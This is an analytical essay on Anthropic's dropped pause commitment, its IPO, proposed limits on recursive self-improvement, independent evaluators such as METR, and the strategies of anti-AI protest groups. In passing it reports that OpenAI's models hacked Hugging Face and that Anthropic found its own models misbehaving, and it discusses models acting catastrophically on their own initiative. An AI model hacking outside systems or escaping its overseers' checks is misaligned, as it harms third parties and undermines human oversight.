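Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the clearest test so far of whether its reputation constrains it. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists. The first contains the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what other developers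 do. The second contains the measures it thinks the whole industry would need to take to keep catastrophic risks low, and Anthropic says of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists are furthest apart for AI that can do AI research. The threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that:

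- nobody could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, even with the backing of a leading state
- the developer's own staff couldn't do so either, including the chief executive
- the model itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own initiative.

Anthropic's own plan for that point is to run ambitious security research projects, log all its critical AI development, test its models' behaviour, and publish a report reviewed by an outside expert. It says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. A rejectionist could fairly reply that the company has written down what safety requires and then declined to promise it. Anthropic has at least disclosed the gap, and it says its regular Risk Reports will describe any difference between what it does and what it recommends.

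Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, tests of dangerous abilities turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards it had once envisaged, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, may be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

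These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if a careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. Anthropic adds that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, but admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". It has also kept some commitments to follow the stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which it has to judge for itself.

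The original promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the promise led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. This is the company's own assessment, though the competitors' policies are public. Anthropic also says that it could make these improvements at reasonable cost, and that it changed the policy before reaching the levels where the cost might have become prohibitive. A promise like this can therefore bind a company for a few years and still be dropped before the situation it was meant for arises.

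The public doesn't seem to have punished Anthropic for the change. Four days after it took effect, during the Pentagon dispute, Claude reached the top of the iPhone download chart. Few of the people downloading it probably knew that the company had just given up its best-known safety commitment. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since, and by 8 July was on *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

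### A business that depends on speed

Anthropic explains in its prospectus why slowing down would be expensive. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that new models drive customers' usage and therefore Anthropic's revenue, and that the company calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Customers could leave if the releases stopped. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

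Anthropic also has about $450 billion in mostly non-cancelable cloud contracts over seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz estimates its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could probably survive a short pause, but a long one would leave it paying for computers it wasn't fully using.

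Recursive self-improvement (RSI) sharpens the conflict. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting RSI at the core of the business plan, because Anthropic says it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't "close the loop". But Anthropic also lists RSI among its risks, because models might pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and new models might arrive too quickly for the company to test and safeguard them, as CBS News reports.

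Inc. Russia reports that, in an amended version of the filing, Anthropic added that its internal assessments suggest it could soon see a sharp acceleration of progress, and that it has sometimes noticed jumps in its models' abilities only after it finished building them. It had not classified any existing model as past its threshold for such acceleration. It also promised to keep people involved in AI development even if full automation becomes possible, and said it might write this promise into the RSP. Doing so would constrain the company if the RSP specified what those people must be able to stop.

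Anthropic's shareholders may be less of an obstacle to slowing down than they seem. One special share gives the founders as a group 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, so they could choose caution over profit with little fear of being outvoted by investors. The same share also protects them from investors who want more caution. In *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, published in The Business Times, Reuters describes the tension between offering the public a stake in the company and arguing for concentrated control of it.

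The company's prospectus gives no figure for safety spending and says that the returns are uncertain. In September the company said that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. Without the same figure from OpenAI or Google, nobody can tell whether the company with the most cautious reputation also devotes the largest share of its research computing to safety.

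### What Anthropic has done since its call to slow down

Anthropic began to talk more favourably about slowing down in June 2026. It said the world should keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" three days after confidentially filing to sell shares, as the Miami Herald points out. It also planned to bring together policymakers, researchers and civil society to discuss RSI, according to Nolan (2026). In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for frontier companies to slow down together and promised evaluators inside Anthropic.

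Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS reports that the company said at the launch that it had called for a slower pace largely because it expected that someone could soon train models able to fully automate AI research, and that the call did not concern today's models. Wanting to slow down only as a particular danger approaches is consistent with releasing a model now. But today's models help to build the next ones, and a company that slows down only at a threshold has to recognise it in time, which Anthropic says it has found difficult.

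Anthropic has moved fastest on the evaluators. Six days after the essay, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

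The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is more independent. METR accepts no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

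These terms seem to have come from hard bargaining. According to NDTV, Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

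| Anthropic's promise | Made | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards can't keep up | September 2023 | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Publish Risk Reports every three to six months | February 2026 | Reports include those of February and August |
| Let independent evaluators work inside the company | September 2026 | Six METR staff have broad access; other evaluators have less |
| Slow down together with other frontier companies | September 2026 | Anthropic won't do it alone |
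| Keep people involved in AI development | Autumn 2026 | Anthropic may add this to the RSP |

Anthropic has kept the promises that produce information and dropped or postponed those that would stop it from building something. METR's staff can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but they can't prevent the company from training it. Anthropic's managers compare the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners are backed by a government that can punish the bank.

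Information from evaluators can still lead to constraints on a developer. A legislator with a critical METR report can make a stronger case for a law than one who has only the company's word, and the evaluators might notice a broken promise that outsiders would miss. Whether the arrangement entrenches Anthropic depends on what legislators do after reading a reassuring report.

An endorsement, like the one Anthropic gave the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, requires little of a company until somebody acts on it. The training pauses of summer 2026 required more. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in part of its training earlier that month. These pauses were short and covered only some of the companies' work, but they show that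 a frontier developer can stop some of its work without waiting for everyone else.

### What moved the company?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause five months after the hunger strike outside its office. If rejectionists had pushed it into greater caution, one might expect it to have tightened its commitments after their protests. The call to preserve the option of a pause came about three months after the march of March 2026, but Anthropic linked that call to signs that AI was starting to speed up AI research, which would have worried it even without the march.

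Campaigners might have contributed indirectly to the loss of the promise. Anthropic cited the political climate as one reason for version 3.0, and a month earlier Amodei had blamed sensational campaigners for that climate. If he was right, radicals helped to free the company from its commitment without improving its reputation. But his account is unproven, and a company that wants to drop a promise has an interest in blaming circumstances.

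Incidents explain the summer's pauses better than reputation does. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had found its own models misbehaving. OpenAI paused too, although it did not have the same reputation for caution to protect, so a frightening enough incident was apparently enough to cause a pause.

Staff probably affected the timing of Amodei's essay, which appeared four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation and warning. They are less likely to explain all of its content, since METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the previous year and the company had talked in June about slowing down. Coxon and the rejectionists both called for a pause, but he had worked at two frontier companies and could have reached that position without them.

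Competition is harder to rule out as an explanation. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after a quarter in which customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, and a company that has fallen behind benefits if everyone slows down. In Mowshowitz's opinion, Opus 5.5 then put Anthropic back in front. Anthropic still went ahead with METR's access, which counts slightly against the cynical explanation, although evaluators don't slow the company down.

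The coming share sale gave Anthropic another motive. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the September warnings might be "PR and marketing" before Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares. But AI stocks fell sharply after Amodei's essay, and it would be odd for a company to seek that two months before its own offering.

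## What could opponents do if the argument is right?

Suppose an organiser at PauseAI becomes convinced that his marches make Anthropic look reasonable and therefore harder to constrain. He could still have reason to continue, because he marches for a law that would bind every frontier company. The help to Anthropic is a side effect he can accept if the marches make that law likely enough.

### The side effect and the law

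One inequality describes his choice. Opposition is worth it if

*C* > *F*

where *C* is the added constraint that opposition brings on all developers, and *F* is the added freedom that it gives the cautious one. The two need a common unit, and one option is percentage points of risk. *C* is then how much the constraint lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe, and *F* is how much the freedom raises it.

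Every number in this example is invented. Without opposition, Congress has a 10 per cent chance of banning recursive self-improvement (RSI), and a ban would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 points. Marches raise the chance of a ban to 12 per cent, so *C* is 2 per cent of 10 points, or 0.20 points. But the marches also make Anthropic look so reasonable by comparison that officials check its models less carefully, which raises the risk by 0.10 points. The marches still lower the risk by 0.10 points overall, so the organiser should carry on even though the argument about Anthropic is right.

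| Invented case | Chance of a ban with marches | *C* | *F* | Worth marching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 12% | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Legislators barely notice the marches | 10.5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| The company gains three times as much freedom | 12% | 0.20 | 0.30 | No |
| The company uses its new standing to defeat the ban | 9% | −0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| The company grows at the expense of more reckless ones | 12% | 0.20 | −0.05 | Yes |

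Under the starting assumptions, the organiser needs the marches to raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point to break even. Nobody knows whether real marches have that large an effect.

The fourth case is the worst for him. He can no longer accept Anthropic's gain in exchange for a law, because the company uses that gain to stop the law. Some critics think this is close to what happens. Raemon (2026), in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, wrote that everything he knew about Anthropic's political work suggested the company was "actively steering towards milquetoast regulations". He also suspected that OpenAI would be less committed to RSI if Anthropic were less committed. If so, pressure on Anthropic alone would restrain a competitor too, and *C* would be larger than it looks.

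The last case depends on what the organiser thinks of the other companies. If a researcher who joins Anthropic would otherwise have joined a more careless developer, Anthropic's good reputation may have lowered the risk. An organiser who considers all frontier companies equally dangerous would see the researcher's choice as neither a gain nor a loss.

The table compares marching with doing nothing, but the organiser could also campaign differently. He should do so if he can keep most of *C* while giving Anthropic less of *F*. Two protests in San Francisco show how hard it is to predict who will benefit.

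### 19 November 2026

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the group Ban RSI rallied outside the company's office. The group's demand, in *Their IPO. Our lives*, is that "the next generation of AIs must not be put towards AI research." Raemon describes the main request as a government ban, a voluntary halt by the companies, or both. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Kokotajlo said autonomous AI development was something "a comic book supervillain mad scientist" would pursue, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

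Later that day, members of Stop AI blocked the entrance, and police arrested four of them. Stop AI wants much more than Ban RSI does. When it protested at OpenAI in February 2025, it demanded that the company shut down and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Police made three arrests at that protest.

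A legislator who heard about both protests would have four positions to compare: no limits on AI, Anthropic's own safeguards, a ban on RSI, and a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. If she already fears AI, she will probably dismiss the idea of no limits, which leaves Ban RSI between Anthropic and Stop AI. If she thinks a permanent ban is absurd, she may dismiss Stop AI instead, which leaves Anthropic between no limits and Ban RSI. The two protests could therefore help either Anthropic or Ban RSI, depending on which extreme she dismisses.

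Other audiences would have made different comparisons. Investors could compare Anthropic with OpenAI and Google, and Coxon said it "literally doesn't matter whether they invest". Anthropic's staff would have recognised a former colleague at the rally, which might have made Ban RSI look like the reasonable critic beside Stop AI. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, doubted that the staff would listen at all, telling reporters that some had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

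About 30 people protested at the Nasdaq exchange in New York over tech oligarchs, immigration enforcement and surveillance cameras. They probably saw Anthropic as another very rich company rather than as a moderate one.

### What the press made of it

Reporters disagreed about how radical the protesters were. Africanews' *US: Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO* presented the rally as a call for regulation and public accountability, quoted the chant "build it at a human pace", and left out the arrests. A reader would have taken Ban RSI for a moderate group. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*, which summarises a Guardian report, described the protesters on both coasts as opponents of AI development, but also reported Ban RSI's narrower demand. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, called them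 "AI researchers and community members". Two days earlier, when Stop AI protested alone and sang about losing privacy, KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* called it an "anti-AI advocacy group".

Reports differed even on the size of the crowd. IBTimes UK reported more than 100 people, while UA.News reported about three dozen from the two groups by 11:00, when the rally was due to start. The smaller figure was probably an early count.

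Two of these articles also connected the protesters' fears with Anthropic's own statements. IBTimes UK noted that Anthropic had acknowledged in its prospectus that AI systems designing their successors without supervision would not be safe. UA.News reported Ban RSI's demand, then noted that Amodei had given a similar warning. Readers could have concluded that Anthropic was honest, or that it was doing something it knew to be dangerous, but neither article made the company look moderate by contrast with cranks.

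Eleven days after the rally, Amodei published an essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article that quotes his announcement, reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Amodei asked Congress for a "speed limit" on RSI that would make a new model wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one and let a qualified agency extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work.

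The rally may have had nothing to do with this. Anthropic had told investors before the protest that it was considering changes to keep people in control of AI development, and Amodei said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. But his proposal falls between Ban RSI's demand and having no law. If legislators who would have supported a ban now settle for a waiting period, the radicals will have helped the company's milder proposal, as the argument predicts. A compulsory waiting period for every developer would still be a gain for the protesters if Congress would otherwise have done nothing.

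Not everyone considered Amodei's proposal moderate. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called it "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He objected that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to shut it off. He also argued that large companies would end up writing the rules.

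### Naming the company

Opponents who don't want Anthropic to benefit from the contrast could accuse it by name. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published the day before the protests, did this in its title. Ban RSI's page also names Anthropic and quotes its prospectus against it, including the claim that each Claude model "assists in building the next". A legislator who has read that will find it harder to treat Anthropic as a neutral adviser on how to regulate RSI.

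Opponents who name a company may still help its reputation if their tone is friendly. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, praised the rally's energy and its turnout at short notice but complained that it was "way too friendly to Anthropic". One sign read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". Another, "What did METR see?", made sense only to people who follow AI safety closely. One speaker ended with "shut it down!", then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli thinks a reporter would have seen a "family squabble", with Anthropic as an ally that needed scolding.

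Tadepalli has a point about the public, who can't be expected to work out what the signs mean. But the friendliness is also useful. He himself quotes a remark from another account of the protest: "It's conflicting because we actually like these people." Critics who stay on good terms with Anthropic's researchers are more likely to hear what worries those researchers, and a researcher considering resigning may find it easier to join people who don't despise her.

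Singling out the most careful company also weakens the reward for being careful. In the privacy game, people playing activists went easier on the firm that regulated itself, which gave both firms a reason to self-regulate. If campaigners reserve their harshest attacks for Anthropic, a competitor may learn that promising nothing is safer. Campaigners can reduce this risk by targeting the other companies next. Elliot Callender, who began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in late November, said he would go to OpenAI next, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. He reasoned that a strike of more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic".

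Attacks can also backfire, as the argument about Anthropic would predict. A legislator who finds an accusation exaggerated may sympathise with the accused company.

### A demand from outside the companies

Opponents could help another group take the middle ground instead of trying to push Anthropic out of it. An independent group might ask for compulsory audits and a long waiting period for new models, with penalties that no company had helped to draft. These demands would sound mild next to Stop AI's, and the group might benefit from the contrast, as Friends of the Earth seems to have benefited from the contrast with Just Stop Oil.

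Some groups already make demands that fall far short of a moratorium and don't depend on trusting Anthropic. Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’* reports that on the day of the share sale, Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Action said that "a trillion-dollar valuation is not a plan for the rest of us". She asked for leaders who would rein in AI companies, make them pay for harm and give workers bargaining power over how employers use AI.

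Of the four responses, this one has the best supporting evidence but is also the most expensive. A group needs staff who can answer a legislator's technical questions, and the people best able to do that often work for AI companies or hope to work with them. Moderate proposals can also fail. SB 1047, which applied only to the largest models, would have required safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, and California's governor vetoed it. Some activists concluded that bargaining for modest rules was pointless until a pause became politically plausible.

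Anthropic can always move closer to its opponents' position. Once Amodei has asked for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, an outside group that asks for 90 is agreeing with him. To compete, the group would have to focus on matters where a company's interests differ from the public's, such as who decides when the wait may end and what happens to a developer that ignores it.

### Credit for acts that outsiders can check

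Rejectionists could praise particular things Anthropic does while refusing to praise the company. Saying "Anthropic let METR's staff in" commits a campaigner to much less than saying "Anthropic is the responsible one", and it gives other companies a specific act to copy.

The worry behind this is safety washing, in which a company makes token gestures towards safety and gains a reputation for caution. The forum post *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* argues that AI safety is losing ground to it. If opponents gave credit only for acts that can be checked, such gestures would be less useful. They could apply the same rule to blame. A PauseAI volunteer describes a campaign in which organisers accused Google DeepMind of breaking specific promises about testing, and says they considered how the company's staff would feel.

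Anthropic's November announcements show where the rule is hard to apply. METR's team inside the company might be able to confirm that a new model did no research on its successors for 14 days. The six-week delay is harder to verify because, even if outsiders eventually learn when training began, they can't easily tell whether it would otherwise have begun in November or whether the company was ready. A campaigner could reasonably give credit for the 14-day restriction and wait for evidence about the delay.

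Companies would also have a reason to choose acts that are easy to check over acts that matter more. And a voter who hears a harsh critic praise one thing about Anthropic may think better of the whole company because the praise came from a critic. Rankings have a similar problem, since some company must come first and can advertise that even if its score is poor.

### Asking for less

If an extreme demand makes the company look moderate, a milder demand should do so less. A milder demand, such as a ban on one kind of research, could also appeal to people who would never support a general moratorium. Wider appeal matters because, in the earlier example of 100 legislative staff, the company's policy lost support overall when the stricter option was popular enough.

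However, journalists may not notice that opponents have softened their demand. In September 2025, Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reports that he wanted the company's chief executive to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other companies also stopped. This was a milder demand than that of Guido Reichstadter, the founder of Stop AI, who was asking Anthropic to stop outright, but The San Francisco Standard covered both men under the headline *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025).

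The same thing happened after the march in March 2026. Republic World (2026) reported that the marchers wanted company leaders to commit to a conditional pause, while Futurism reported a demand for a "complete stop to AI development". The press conveyed Ban RSI's demand more clearly in November, perhaps because it named a single practice to ban. "Pause if the others do" is a broad demand with a condition that a headline writer can drop.

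If opponents softened their demand, they would give up a position they believe in and might barely change Anthropic's reputation, since radical demands helped moderates only a little in the experiments.

### Moderates, radicals and the pincer

People who fear AI also disagree about whether to be radicals. Buck Shlegeris, in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, defines radicals as people who want costly restrictions on AI development, such as those at PauseAI and MIRI. He considers himself a moderate. At the nonprofit Redwood Research, he looks for fairly cheap safety measures and tries to persuade companies to adopt them.

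Shlegeris argues that this work keeps his thinking honest. His audience is mostly company staff who know a great deal about AI, so they notice when he bluffs, and they sometimes change his mind. Radicals have to win the attention of politicians and the public, who know less about it. He says many radicals he knows spend nearly all their time on what is persuasive and often seem sloppy to him. But he doesn't think this shows moderates have the better strategy. He is enthusiastic about many radical projects, and he warns that working inside an AI company can distort people's thinking.

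Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied that people who want to sound moderate end up believing things because they sound moderate. His main example was a 2020 forecast whose median date for extremely powerful AI was about 2050. Other readers objected that the forecast had also included about a 25 per cent chance of such AI by 2040, and that someone can use moderate methods without holding moderate beliefs.

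Another commenter compared Shlegeris to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It is easier to get good feedback on "what cheap measure would this company accept?" than on "how could governments prevent a catastrophe?", but the second question may matter more. Someone else pointed out that it is hard to see friends as doing harm. Shlegeris's defenders answered that he mostly deals with safety researchers.

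The most important part of the exchange for the argument about Anthropic is Shlegeris's statement that he can share most of his harsher opinions privately with the people who need to hear them. That may well make him more effective inside the companies. But legislators never hear those conversations, so a moderate who criticises in private leaves the company he advises free to take the middle position in public.

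The PauseAI volunteer who described the DeepMind campaign suggested that radicals could prepare an audience for moderates to persuade. He said he campaigned to express his real position, not to create this effect, but the possibility made him less worried about doing harm if he turned out to be on the wrong side. The idea is plausible if the moderate is an independent group that wants a law, but less so if the moderate is Anthropic's lobbyist, who works for a company the radicals oppose.

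Leahy and Alfour reject this kind of planning. In their 2023 attack on support for responsible scaling policies, they argued that everyone who believes AI progress should stop ought to say so publicly, even if honesty seems likely to raise the risk of catastrophe. They thought honesty would lower that risk in the long run. They argued that people who hide a view because it sounds extreme help to keep it extreme, writing "YOU ARE the Overton window". They imagined safety organisations and funders announcing that progress should stop, safety teams at the companies repeating it, and company leaders eventually joining in, by which point nobody could look moderate by disagreeing with a fringe.

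Coxon's resignation was a small test of this. Colleagues backed him in public, and members of Congress then sought out Nate Soares of MIRI, but it is only one case. Leahy and Alfour admit that the first person to speak suffers most, because he will look like a crank until enough others join him. Their plan also includes no instructions for people like Shlegeris, who can state their beliefs openly and still prefer to work on safeguards that need few resources.
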